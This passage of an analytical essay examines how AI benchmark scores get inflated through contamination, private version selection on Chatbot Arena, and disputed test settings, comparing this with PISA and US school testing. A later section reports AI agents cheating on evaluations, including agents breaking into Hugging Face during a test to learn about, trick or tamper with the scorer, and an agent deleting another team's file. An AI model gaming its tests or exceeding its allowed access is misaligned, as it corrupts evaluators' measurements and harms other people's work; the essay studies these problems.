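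In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised others to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI examined the remaining failures and found two faults, one that raised the score and one that lowered it.

Some of the automatic tests rejected correct solutions. In one task, they required a function name that the description never mentioned. OpenAI's engineers reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model could not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 82 of them, or 59.4%. That percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI reviewed only tasks that were hard for o3. But those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If a model could pass them only with inside knowledge, and all the other tasks were sound,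 a model without that knowledge could score at most 83.6%.

The models had also been exposed to information about the tasks before the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option called "edit_only", which the task description did not ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote that this option might have been added around version 4.1 of the software, which was correct. If prior exposure explains all 31 successes, it raised the model's score by 6.2 percentage points (31 of the 500 tasks). This is only a rough estimate, because some of the 31 may have been lucky guesses and exposure may also have helped on easier tasks.

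OpenAI had GPT-5 question other models about each task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach according to what worked. A second model judged how much their answers revealed, and another check made sure GPT-5 had not given the answer away. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly from a fragment of the task description. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited a task's description and fix from its identification number.

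This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but it does not show which developer gained the most, because OpenAI gives examples for each model but does not say how many tasks each could recall. The recall also does not show that any developer trained on the tasks deliberately, since the fixes had been online for years in projects that developers use to train their models to program.

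OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same questioning turned up fewer and milder cases of contamination in Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix. Verified and Pro contain different tasks, so the difference between a model's scores on them does not estimate inflation the way the difference between GSM8K and GSM1k scores did. OpenAI uses the public part of Pro, which may also become contaminated. Verified lasted 18 months. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years, and recommend hidden test sets with strict access controls.

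### New contests and hidden puzzles

Mathematics contests provide new questions every year, so AI researchers don't have to write them. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), for school students, sets six new problems each summer and keeps them secret until the contest. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both achieved gold-medal scores in 2025. In *Daniel Litt AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, an interview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt said that basically every leading model had reached gold on the most recent Olympiad.

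The models could not have memorised solutions to unpublished problems, but they had decades of earlier Olympiad problems to learn from. A good result therefore does not rule out training on the test task. Human contestants also prepare with past problems, and few people would say that a gold medallist is bad at mathematics.

Contests are too short to measure small amounts of score inflation. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which developers often use as a benchmark, has 30 questions a year. For a model that gets 80% of them right, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. Inflation as large as Yi-6B-Chat's on GSM8K might not show up in a model's result on a new AIME. The difficulty also varies from year to year, so a lower score on the latest contest may just mean the problems were harder.

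ARC-AGI, which is unrelated to the ARC science test, uses both public and hidden puzzles. In each puzzle, the model has to work out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and apply it to a new one. Wohnig and colleagues rate its resistance to contamination as only partial, and cite reports that companies have spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computation to get a top score. A company can generate any number of similar grids for training, even though it can't memorise the hidden ones. If a model did better on the public puzzles than on the hidden ones, it might have been trained on the public ones, or the hidden ones might be harder. Two sets can differ greatly in difficulty even if their designers try to match them, as happened with ImageNet.

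### Proofs that no answer key contained

In 2026, AI systems solved many previously unsolved mathematical problems. These problems had no answers to memorise, so if developers had only taught their models to recognise benchmark questions, the models should have been useless on them.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal versions of the company's Claude model, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that dates from 1859. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, also lists a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis among the recent AI results.

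Memorisation is still possible in a few cases, because a list of open problems can be out of date. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a website about Paul Erdős's mathematical questions changed from "open" to "solved" in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025. Some had been solved years earlier, and someone had only rediscovered the solution. An AI model's answer to an "open" problem may likewise be an old proof from its training data. This is plausible for an obscure problem, but not for the Riemann hypothesis, because a solution would have been famous.

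The proofs are therefore strong evidence against the view that progress in AI mathematics is mostly an illusion created by benchmarks. They are much weaker evidence about whether any given score is accurate, because a score estimates how often a particular model succeeds at a certain kind of task, while a proof shows that a system succeeded at least once. Suppose two models both score 90% on a public mathematics benchmark, but on new questions the first scores 90% and the second scores 82%. Both might prove an important theorem, and the second model's benchmark score would still be inflated.

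The number of problems attempted is also missing, and a company that announces ten solved problems may have tried hundreds. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the AI newsletter writer thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that finding the solutions to these ten took about $2,000 worth of computation at its public prices. The low cost makes an enormous search less likely, but we still don't know how many other problems the model failed to solve. Astra and the Claude models that Alpöge used were also unreleased at the time, so the results were not direct evidence about the models that customers could buy.

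Success in mathematics also doesn't imply success elsewhere. Computers can check a formal proof, so developers can reward correct work in training more easily than they could for, say, legal advice. Even within mathematics, the ability is uneven. *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (dynomight, 2026) estimates that AI makes the author about 50% more productive, because it is good at some parts of the work and still poor at others. A developer that concentrated on mathematics because it was easy to reward could produce models that write real proofs but improve less at other tasks.

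Epoch AI has built a benchmark entirely from unsolved problems, with the list fixed in advance so that outsiders can count failures as well as successes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* explains that earlier AI solutions were hard to judge because it was unclear whether the problems mattered and how hard people had tried to solve them. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that mathematicians sort the benchmark's problems by importance.

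However, an open problem is no use for testing later models once a model has solved it and someone has published the proof, whereas PISA can reuse a secret question in the next round. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Willison (2026) quotes, warned in September that people were mining the supply of good open problems in a "non-renewable fashion". He added that researchers may stop sharing promising ideas for fear that others will use AI to solve the problems first.

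## Leaderboard records: which AI results are submitted and published

A published score can be accurate for the model tested and still mislead, because the developer may have tested several versions and withheld the weaker scores. A country can raise its PISA average in a similar way by excluding weak students. Some of this selection by developers is visible in leaderboard data, and contractors, former staff and people who reran the tests have revealed more.

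### The best of 27

Suppose a developer enters N equally good versions of a model on a leaderboard. Each version's rating is its true level plus a random error with standard deviation σ, because each receives a limited number of votes. If the developer publishes only the highest rating, it will exceed the true level by an average of

c × σ

where c is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve.

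| Versions tested | c | Expected gain if σ is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

With 27 versions, the developer gains about 20 points without improving anything. On Chatbot Arena, a 20-point lead means winning 53% of visitors' votes. Visitors would hardly notice the difference, but it can move a model up several places where scores are close.

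A standard error of 10 points is realistic for a new entry. When contests are close and there are no ties, a rating's standard error after n votes is about 347/√n points, or 10 points after 1,200 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

In practice the versions also differ in quality. If their true scores have a standard deviation of τ, the highest-scoring of 27 will be about 2√(σ² + τ²) above the versions' average, and luck will account for σ²/(σ² + τ²) of that lead. When σ and τ are both 10, the lead is about 28 points, and half of it is luck that will fade as new votes come in.

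### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

The number 27 comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which combined records of about two million Chatbot Arena votes on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Those records leave out private tests, so the team also collected about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025, in which they asked the anonymous models who had made them. If a model's answers consistently named the same company, the team attributed it to that company.

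"The Leaderboard Illusion," a 2025 paper about Chatbot Arena, counted 27 private model versions that Meta tested there before releasing Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had 16 more on the site's separate leaderboard for images. The paper found none from academic labs. A company could compare its versions' scores and release one without publishing the other scores.

The count is approximate because a model can be wrong about who made it, and it covers a period that included a major Meta launch. But the site's operator, now called Arena, does not dispute that companies test many versions privately. Arena writes in *Our response* that any developer may do so if there is capacity, and that large companies enter more models because they build more. The claim that Meta picked its public entry by rating is an inference, because Singh and colleagues never saw the private scores.

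The two sides also disagree about whether the practice was secret. Singh and colleagues call it an undisclosed policy known only to a few companies, while Arena points out that it published rules for unreleased models in March 2024. Arena also promised to revise the rules to "explicitly state" that every developer may test several versions, which suggests that the published rules had not made this clear.

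To measure the benefit of a second entry, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error overlap. With margins of about 21 points on each score, identical models would differ by at least 17 points roughly a quarter of the time. A second entry helps because this random variation gives the same model another chance at a higher score. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, so one version was probably better at winning votes.

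The paper's simulations are less useful. Its summary puts the gain from testing 10 versions at about 100 points, while the main text puts the gain from 20 versions at about 50. By the formula above, the first gain would require the versions' scores to have a standard deviation of 65 points, and the second 27 points. Arena objects that the team chose the spread of scores arbitrarily, and estimates a gain of about 11 points from 50 versions with 3,000 votes each. The formula gives 14, so luck alone could plausibly produce the gain Arena estimates.

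Arena argues that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. This argument is reasonable if customers then get the winning version, and if what pleases the site's visitors is also what customers need.

The team had a stake in the outcome because most of the senior researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They began the study after noticing that a Cohere model appeared less often than its rivals. Arena says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. According to the paper, Cohere had never used private testing before the study and did so then to measure its effect.

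### Votes as training material

Each contest also gives the developer a real user's request, which it can use in training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%. All 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and another 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

Arena countered that open models accounted for 40.9%, not 8.8%. Singh and colleagues' 8.8% leaves out open-weight models such as Meta's. Including them brings the figure to 38.6%, close to Arena's.

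The imbalance is partly because the site shows some models more often than others. On its busiest day, a Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of contests, compared with 3.3% for one from Reka, a small start-up. Arena says it favours the best models, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. Companies that run their own models also see every request sent to those models, whereas developers who rely on another firm's servers may have to ask Arena for a 20% share of the requests.

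Requests to the site repeat often enough for old ones to be useful. Of the requests sent to Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To test how much training on such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained a small model on three mixtures of examples. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests taken from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge.

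| Share of training examples from Chatbot Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains were specific to the leaderboard. But MMLU is a poor test of that conclusion, because a model can get better at answering people's requests without learning more law or chemistry. Requests from another chat service would have been a fairer test.

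Arena objected that ArenaHard has fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't measure gains in human votes. That is true, but ArenaHard rankings usually match Arena's closely, and a change this large would probably have some effect on votes too. The experiment shows what a developer could gain from using the data this way. Singh and colleagues think companies probably do this, but have no direct evidence that any has.

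### Models that disappear from the ranking

Arena's software listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in contests. These included 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight ones and 89% of fully open-source ones. The differences are modest, and some of the retired models were simply old.

Retiring models can distort the ranking because the mix of questions changes over time. The share of requests in English fell from over 80% in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025, while the Russian share rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. A retired model that was good at Russian would keep a rating from when few requests were in Russian. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues with four models and two kinds of task, withdrawing one model halfway through changed the order of the others. They made up the win rates, so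 the simulation cannot show how many real models are ranked wrongly.

### The Llama 4 that people could not download

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and announced that its Maverick model had scored 1417 on Chatbot Arena. That put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The score came from what the announcement called an "experimental chat version", which was not the Maverick that people could download. Willison admits in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that he missed the phrase at first.

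The site's operator then published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. The model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the model fell from second to fifth when the site adjusted for length and formatting. The standard version ranked 32nd once it was tested. Luck in the voting cannot plausibly explain a difference that large.

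Meta said in its defence that it experiments with many versions. A spokesperson quoted by The Technology Express described the entry as a "chat-optimized version" that also did well on the leaderboard. Meta had labelled it experimental, and heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the site's rules did not specifically forbid customised models. The operator nonetheless said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please voters, and that the operator was updating its own policies (Willison, 2025).

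Some people also accused Meta of training on benchmark questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI work, replied that this was "simply not true" and that "we would never do that". He attributed the uneven quality users saw to unfinished software at the services running the model, according to VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs*.

Yann LeCun provided more evidence as he left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist. He told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports. LeCun was not a neutral witness, because he was critical of Meta's AI operation and was leaving to found his own company, but what he said fits what the leaderboard data had already shown. His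 account supports the charge that Meta switched versions but does not address whether it trained on test questions.

Meta admitted only to entering a customised version of Llama 4, but *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) calls this an "admitted manipulation" of the model's results.

### Who had the FrontierMath answers?

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, written by professional mathematicians for Epoch AI. When Epoch AI announced it in November 2024, many people believed that no AI company could see the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of the problems, while no other model had solved more than about 2%. The same day, an updated version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support.

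A month later, after a contractor complained online, Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, confirmed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to many of the problems and solutions (Fortune, 2025). More than 60 mathematicians had contributed, and most had thought their work would stay private, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

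Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. Epoch AI could test any company's models on them, but needed OpenAI's permission to share them or to disclose OpenAI's involvement. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but it told only some of them, which Besiroglu called a mistake.

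OpenAI had also promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Besiroglu mentioned a separate set of problems, unseen by OpenAI, that would allow independent testing. In the comments on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the contractor's post, a reader quoted Epoch AI's lead mathematician as saying that this set was still in development. So nobody had used it to check the o3 score. The lead mathematician thought the score was legitimate but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

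The documents and Epoch AI's statements establish the funding, the access and the delay in disclosing them. They contain no evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, and an OpenAI researcher has denied that the company trained on them or used them to guide o3's development.

Later results give some support to that denial. OpenAI has access to 28 of the 48 problems in the hardest part of the benchmark, and Epoch AI withholds the other 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, including five of the withheld ones. The model therefore solved 25% of the withheld problems and 11% of those OpenAI had access to. If access had helped, one would expect the reverse. With only eight solved problems, however, the comparison could miss a moderate advantage, and GPT-5 Pro is a later model than o3.

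Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they start work. It also planned a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the benchmark's page as of June 2026, states that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset. Disclosure has improved, but OpenAI still has an advantage over its competitors. For its newer benchmark of unsolved problems, Epoch AI charges for access to the programs that check solutions and commits to offering everyone the same terms.

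### How a hidden test leaks through its scores

Even if the company promises not to train on test questions, it can still run each new version on the test and keep the changes that raise the score. Several commenters on the contractor's post worried more about this than about training.

Scores can reveal information about a test's answers even if the entrant never sees a question, as Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt showed in *The Ladder* (2015), a paper about machine-learning competitions. If a hidden test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, an entrant can submit 100 sets of random answers and learn the score of each. About half will score above 50% by luck. The entrant discards the others, then answers each question with the majority vote of the remaining sets.

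Each surviving set is right slightly more than half the time, and combining about 50 of them adds up their small advantages. The final entry will score about 57% on the hidden test but 50% on new questions. With k submissions and n questions, the false gain is roughly proportional to √(k/n), so a hundred times as many submissions could produce about ten times the gain, until the score nears its maximum.

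Blum and Hardt's remedy is to reveal less. Their Ladder gives an entrant a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Most random submissions then teach the entrant nothing. They prove that the error in the best reported score is at most of the order of

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

For 1,000 questions, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises this limit by only about 12%.

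Real developers submit models they have tried to improve, so the damage is usually smaller than in this attack, as the ImageNet retest suggests. The Ladder also works only if someone else scores the models. It could not have limited what OpenAI learned from FrontierMath, because OpenAI had most of the answers and could score its own models.

On Chatbot Arena, every version gets fresh votes, which makes this kind of attack less useful. But a company that tests 27 versions can still learn what voters like, such as long answers and emoticons.

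### Choosing the settings and the benchmarks

In April 2025, Epoch AI tested o3 itself and got a score of about 10% on FrontierMath, compared with the 25% OpenAI had announced. Business Ghana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* explains that the higher score probably came from a version that used more computation than the one OpenAI released. OpenAI's research chief had mentioned "aggressive test-time compute settings" at the launch. The company had therefore disclosed the settings, but few people who repeated the 25% would have known what they meant.

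The gap was even wider for the smaller o3-mini, which scored 32% in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch AI's. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch AI as saying that the difference may be because OpenAI used better supporting software or more computation, or because the two tests used different sets of problems. Epoch AI added that it did not fully know OpenAI's methods.

A similar dispute arose over SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 on it and got a much lower score than the company had reported. Reiter (2025) concludes from the difference that OpenAI had gamed the benchmark, but this is his interpretation, and he accepts that OpenAI's changes to the set-up could perhaps be justified.

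Scoring settings can affect results even when the evaluator has no model to sell. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, at first marked some of Llama 4's multiple-choice answers wrong because of their wording. After it began to accept "The best answer is A", the smaller Llama 4 model, Scout, rose from 36 to 43 on the company's index, while the larger one, Maverick, gained only one point, according to The Decoder.

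Choosing which benchmarks to announce can mislead in the same way as choosing which versions to submit. Suppose a developer's model and a rival are equally good on 20 benchmarks, and the measured differences between them vary by chance, with a standard deviation of two points. If the developer reports only the five benchmarks where its model does best against the rival, the model will appear to lead by an average of 2.4 points, even though every reported figure is correct. Wohnig and colleagues warn that such selection can create an illusion of strength across the board. Researchers would need the results that companies chose not to publish to find out how often this happens.

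### New rules, and what they leave open

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the score of every version tested, with no retractions, and to limit each developer to a fixed number of private versions, for example three at a time. Arena agreed to less, and planned to mark retired models clearly and label a score "provisional" if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel before release. The label would stay until the released model had received another 2,000 votes.

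Meta's 27 versions would have triggered the label, but a company that tested exactly 10 would avoid it and still get about three-quarters as much benefit from luck. Adding 2,000 new votes also doesn't remove the effect if Arena counts them together with the old ones. If the highest-rated of 27 equally good versions has 3,000 votes and a rating 12.7 points too high, its rating would still be about 7.6 points too high after 2,000 more votes (12.7 × 3,000/5,000). Arena could avoid this by calculating the public rating only from votes cast after the developer chose its model.

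Singh and colleagues' data end in April 2025, before the new rules, so they cannot show whether private testing has declined. In August 2026, Branford and Kraft see no sign that growing awareness of such problems has made benchmarks less important in promoting AI models. They concede that widespread intentional misconduct is hard, if not impossible, to prove. Registering every version a company enters before the results are known would at least show how many scores the company could choose from.

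## What PISA predicts for AI benchmarks, and where the comparison fails

An international contractor normally draws the PISA sample before anyone knows how the schools will score, which limits a country's ability to choose who takes the test. AI leaderboards have no equivalent safeguard. The table compares the two systems on this and six other points. Gaming here means anything that raises a score without an equal gain in what the test is meant to measure.

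| Point of comparison | PISA | Public AI benchmarks | Gaming in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of questions | Secret, apart from a few released ones | Often public, sometimes hidden | More likely, unless the questions stay hidden |
| Who bears the stakes | Ministers, while students and teachers gain almost nothing | The developer, which also trains the model | More likely |
| Speed of feedback | Three years between tests, now four | Hours | More likely |
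| Cost of changing preparation | New syllabuses, exams and teacher training | Another round of training | More likely |
| Who administers the test | National centres, under common rules and outside review | Often the developer | More likely |
| Who chooses the entries | A contractor draws schools, which may exclude a few students | The developer | More likely |
| Whether a wider curriculum survives | Other subjects can lose lesson time | One kind of training can improve many skills | Less likely |

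A developer whose model is tested on hidden questions is in roughly the same position as a ministry preparing for PISA. If the questions are public, the developer can also train on the answers, even by accident.

A minister who wants a better PISA rank needs thousands of teachers to change their lessons, and the teachers get nothing for doing so. In an AI company, the managers who want the score also direct the engineers who train the model. Branford and Kraft write that a leading score brings a developer praise, downloads, citations, and the trust of institutions and the public. They add that the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be benchmarked for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so a poor result could keep a product off the market. But customers who find a model worse than its scores suggest can switch to a competitor, which gives developers a reason for restraint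 that ministers do not have.

A country that has entered every round of PISA since 2000 has received nine results. A ministry that responds to the 2025 results cannot test its response until 2029. By then much else will have changed in its schools, and it may never learn which reform made the difference. An AI developer, by contrast, can run a benchmark every day and keep whichever changes raise the score.

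Preparing an AI model for a test is also cheap. In their study of small models, Haupt and colleagues put the cost of fine-tuning at about $0.0002 per example. At that rate, the 100,000 examples used to train their baseline model would cost about $20, compared with an estimated $13,000 for its pretraining. Preparing a leading model for one test would cost far more, but probably still a small part of the cost of building it. By comparison, Germany offered its states €4 billion for all-day schools.

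PISA divides the work of testing among several bodies. According to the OECD's *Quality Standards for PISA* (2024), national centres run the test, while contractors selected by competitive tender develop the questions and process the data. A board of delegates from the participating countries sets priorities, so PISA isn't independent of the countries it ranks, but no single country controls its own result. An AI developer that reports its own score controls almost everything except the questions. For FrontierMath, OpenAI also paid for the questions.

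AI developers also have much more freedom than school systems to choose what they submit for testing. The OECD left Catalonia out of its reports after schools there excluded 23% of the sample, whereas Meta could test 27 model versions privately and withhold the scores of all but one.

The breadth of the curriculum is the only factor that makes gaming less likely in AI, since a developer can add training for a benchmark without taking time from other skills. Customers also use models for work that no benchmark covers, so a model that was good only at benchmarks would sell badly.

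But that protection has gaps. Haupt and colleagues matched questions from several standard benchmarks to kinds of work, then compared these with what 1,500 workers wanted from AI. Few of the questions involved the work that people most wanted AI to improve, and mathematics questions consistently matched workers' wishes less well than other questions did. A developer could do well on all these benchmarks and still neglect much of what workers would find useful.

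### Is PISA the wrong school test?

PISA's designers wanted to find out whether students can "apply their knowledge in unfamiliar settings". They keep the questions secret, give different students different questions, report no individual scores and forbid schools to train participants. If these measures work, PISA scores will show little inflation however much governments care about their rank. PISA is therefore a poor test of whether rankings corrupt scores, because the effect should be unusually hard to find there. Its falling averages are also weak evidence that AI benchmarks are reliable, because most public benchmarks lack these protections.

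If this argument is right, high-stakes school tests such as those in Kentucky, Texas and Chicago are a better parallel for public AI benchmarks than PISA is. Teachers knew roughly what to expect, got results every year and, in Texas, gave the test to their own students. Scores could bring rewards or penalties for schools or teachers. A public AI benchmark is closer to these tests than to PISA on the first five points in the table, and these tests had far more score inflation than PISA. Kentucky's early reading gain and Chicago's extra gains in reading and mathematics disappeared completely on audit tests.

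This objection makes the outlook for AI benchmarks worse. If Kentucky is a better parallel than PISA, most of a benchmark gain could be false, rather than the small, hard-to-detect share one would expect from PISA.

Some AI results resemble Kentucky's. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model the same preparation, the newer models' lead on MMLU over older models that had used the same amount of computation fell from 7.3 points to 0.5. But in 2024 the leading models did about as well on new school mathematics problems as on the public ones, a result unlike Kentucky's. The two results are compatible because preparation can account for nearly all of the lead between models even when most of each model's score reflects real ability.

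PISA is still a better parallel than state tests for AI benchmarks that have hidden questions and an outside operator. It also provides better evidence about selection, because its results depend on which few thousand students take part, while a state test covers nearly every student.

The objection assumes that PISA's design protects its scores. But the scores may be fairly accurate only because teachers and students have no reason to inflate them. In that case, copying the design would not protect an AI benchmark, because developers have strong reasons to inflate their scores. To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers would need a test with PISA's design but high stakes for schools.

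Dubai came close to this when inspectors began to report on private schools' progress towards the national PISA target, but the scores of the Emirates as a whole fell between 2012 and 2022. The fall is some evidence that the design works, but the schools may just have prepared badly. The large gains in the Philippines and the Emirates in 2025 will be more informative once researchers can check them against another test.

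### When the test taker acts on the test

A 15-year-old can choose not to try on PISA, but cannot find out how the marking program works or change it. An AI agent is a model that can take actions on a computer, such as running programs and opening files. If it can control the computer that runs the test, it may be able to inspect or change the scoring.

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a cybersecurity test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an account of the incident by staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were sharing messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

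The agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that this was the most common reason in the agents' written reasoning, and that they aimed to trick the scorer or tamper with it. Some agents were instead looking for answers to particular tasks. The agents also wrongly expected the scorer to reject answers that clearly came from cheating. Teachers likewise prepare students for the test they expect, which may differ from the one the students take.

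The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts supplied by OpenAI, nearly all from a single week, and their agreement with the company did not cover its safeguards. Most of the activity came from an internal model, so the incident is weak evidence about the models customers use. An agent's written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to why it acted.

Gray Swan, a security start-up, runs safety tests on models from many developers and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One of these tests measures how often agents cheat, and covers 20 models in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, so rates can differ widely even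 between one company's models.

These rates do not measure score inflation directly, because Gray Swan uses ordinary tasks and counts harmful shortcuts as cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was told to free up storage space and deleted a large file another team was still using.

But differences of this size could easily change a ranking. Suppose two agents can each solve 40% of a benchmark's tasks honestly. Of the remaining tasks, one agent passes 5% by cheating and the other passes 50%. They will score 43% and 70%, although they are equally able.

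Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, measured how much cheating inflated scores on a set of cybersecurity tasks. The 22 models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 26.1% without cheating, so cheating accounted for over a third of the average score. Under the strictest instructions not to cheat, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. The problem may be smaller in other subjects, since cybersecurity tasks require a model to find ways around restrictions.

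Hiding the questions does not stop an agent from looking for the answers or the scorer during the test. Goodhart and Campbell described people who distort a measure because they want a better result, but an AI agent may learn to do so because its training rewarded passing tests, even if its developer did not intend it. However, an agent's actions leave a record, which memorised answers do not, so an evaluator may be able to find the cheating and subtract it from the score.

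### Four predictions and how they have fared

The school evidence supports four predictions about AI benchmarks. The table gives the basis for each and a result that would refute it.

| Prediction | Basis in schools | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Public scores outrun hidden ones | State test scores rose faster than NAEP scores | Models do as well on equally hard hidden questions as on public ones |
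| Selection of entries matters as much as preparation | Missing students raised Sweden's average by an estimated 20 to 30 points, while coaching for low-stakes tests added about 16 | Scores hardly change when developers disclose every version, but change a lot with preparation |
| Measured skills grow faster than unmeasured ones | Chicago's gains in tested subjects were two to four times those in other subjects | Models improve as fast on comparable tasks that nobody ranks |
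| Replacing questions restores information only for a time | Reading scores on Kentucky's new test were heavily inflated within two years | Scores on a replacement benchmark still match scores on fresh questions years later |

Some models score higher on public problems than on hidden ones, but others do not. Several small models scored four to eight points lower on new school-level mathematics problems than on public ones, while most of the strongest models did almost as well on the new ones. On the hardest FrontierMath problems, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro did better on those that OpenAI had not seen than on those the company had seen.

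The largest gap is in programming. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, report that leading models scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro at its release, while comparable models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. They accept that Pro's tasks are longer and harder, but still conclude that the Verified score largely reflected how the models had been trained. The gap alone cannot support that conclusion, because nobody knows how much of it is due to difficulty. A better estimate would compare the suspect model with one that has never seen the public questions:

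inflation ≈ (public score − hidden score, suspect model) − (public score − hidden score, unexposed model)

If the suspect model falls by 47 points and the unexposed model by 40, only seven points are evidence of inflation. The method works for school mathematics, where Zhang and colleagues had two older models that could not have seen the questions. Models old enough to be unexposed to SWE-bench are probably too weak to solve its tasks. Searching for contamination directly does not solve the problem either. Landgrebe and Smith cite a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable detection method.

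Selection is harder to judge because developers rarely disclose how many versions they tried. Chatbot Arena allows a rough comparison with preparation. Publishing the best of 27 equally good versions adds about 20 rating points through luck. In the training experiment by Singh and colleagues, practice on Arena data raised a small model's win rate against a fixed rival from 23.5% to 49.9%. By Arena's rating formula, that is a gain of

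400 × log₁₀(0.499/0.501) − 400 × log₁₀(0.235/0.765) ≈ 204 points

Preparation therefore had about ten times the effect of lucky selection. The true ratio is probably smaller, because the experiment used an AI judge and a model with much room to improve, and because the versions developers choose between in practice also differ in quality. Developers can also combine the two, as Meta did when it customised a version of Llama 4 for conversation and then chose to enter that version. On this evidence, selection matters, but it has not been shown to matter as much as preparation.

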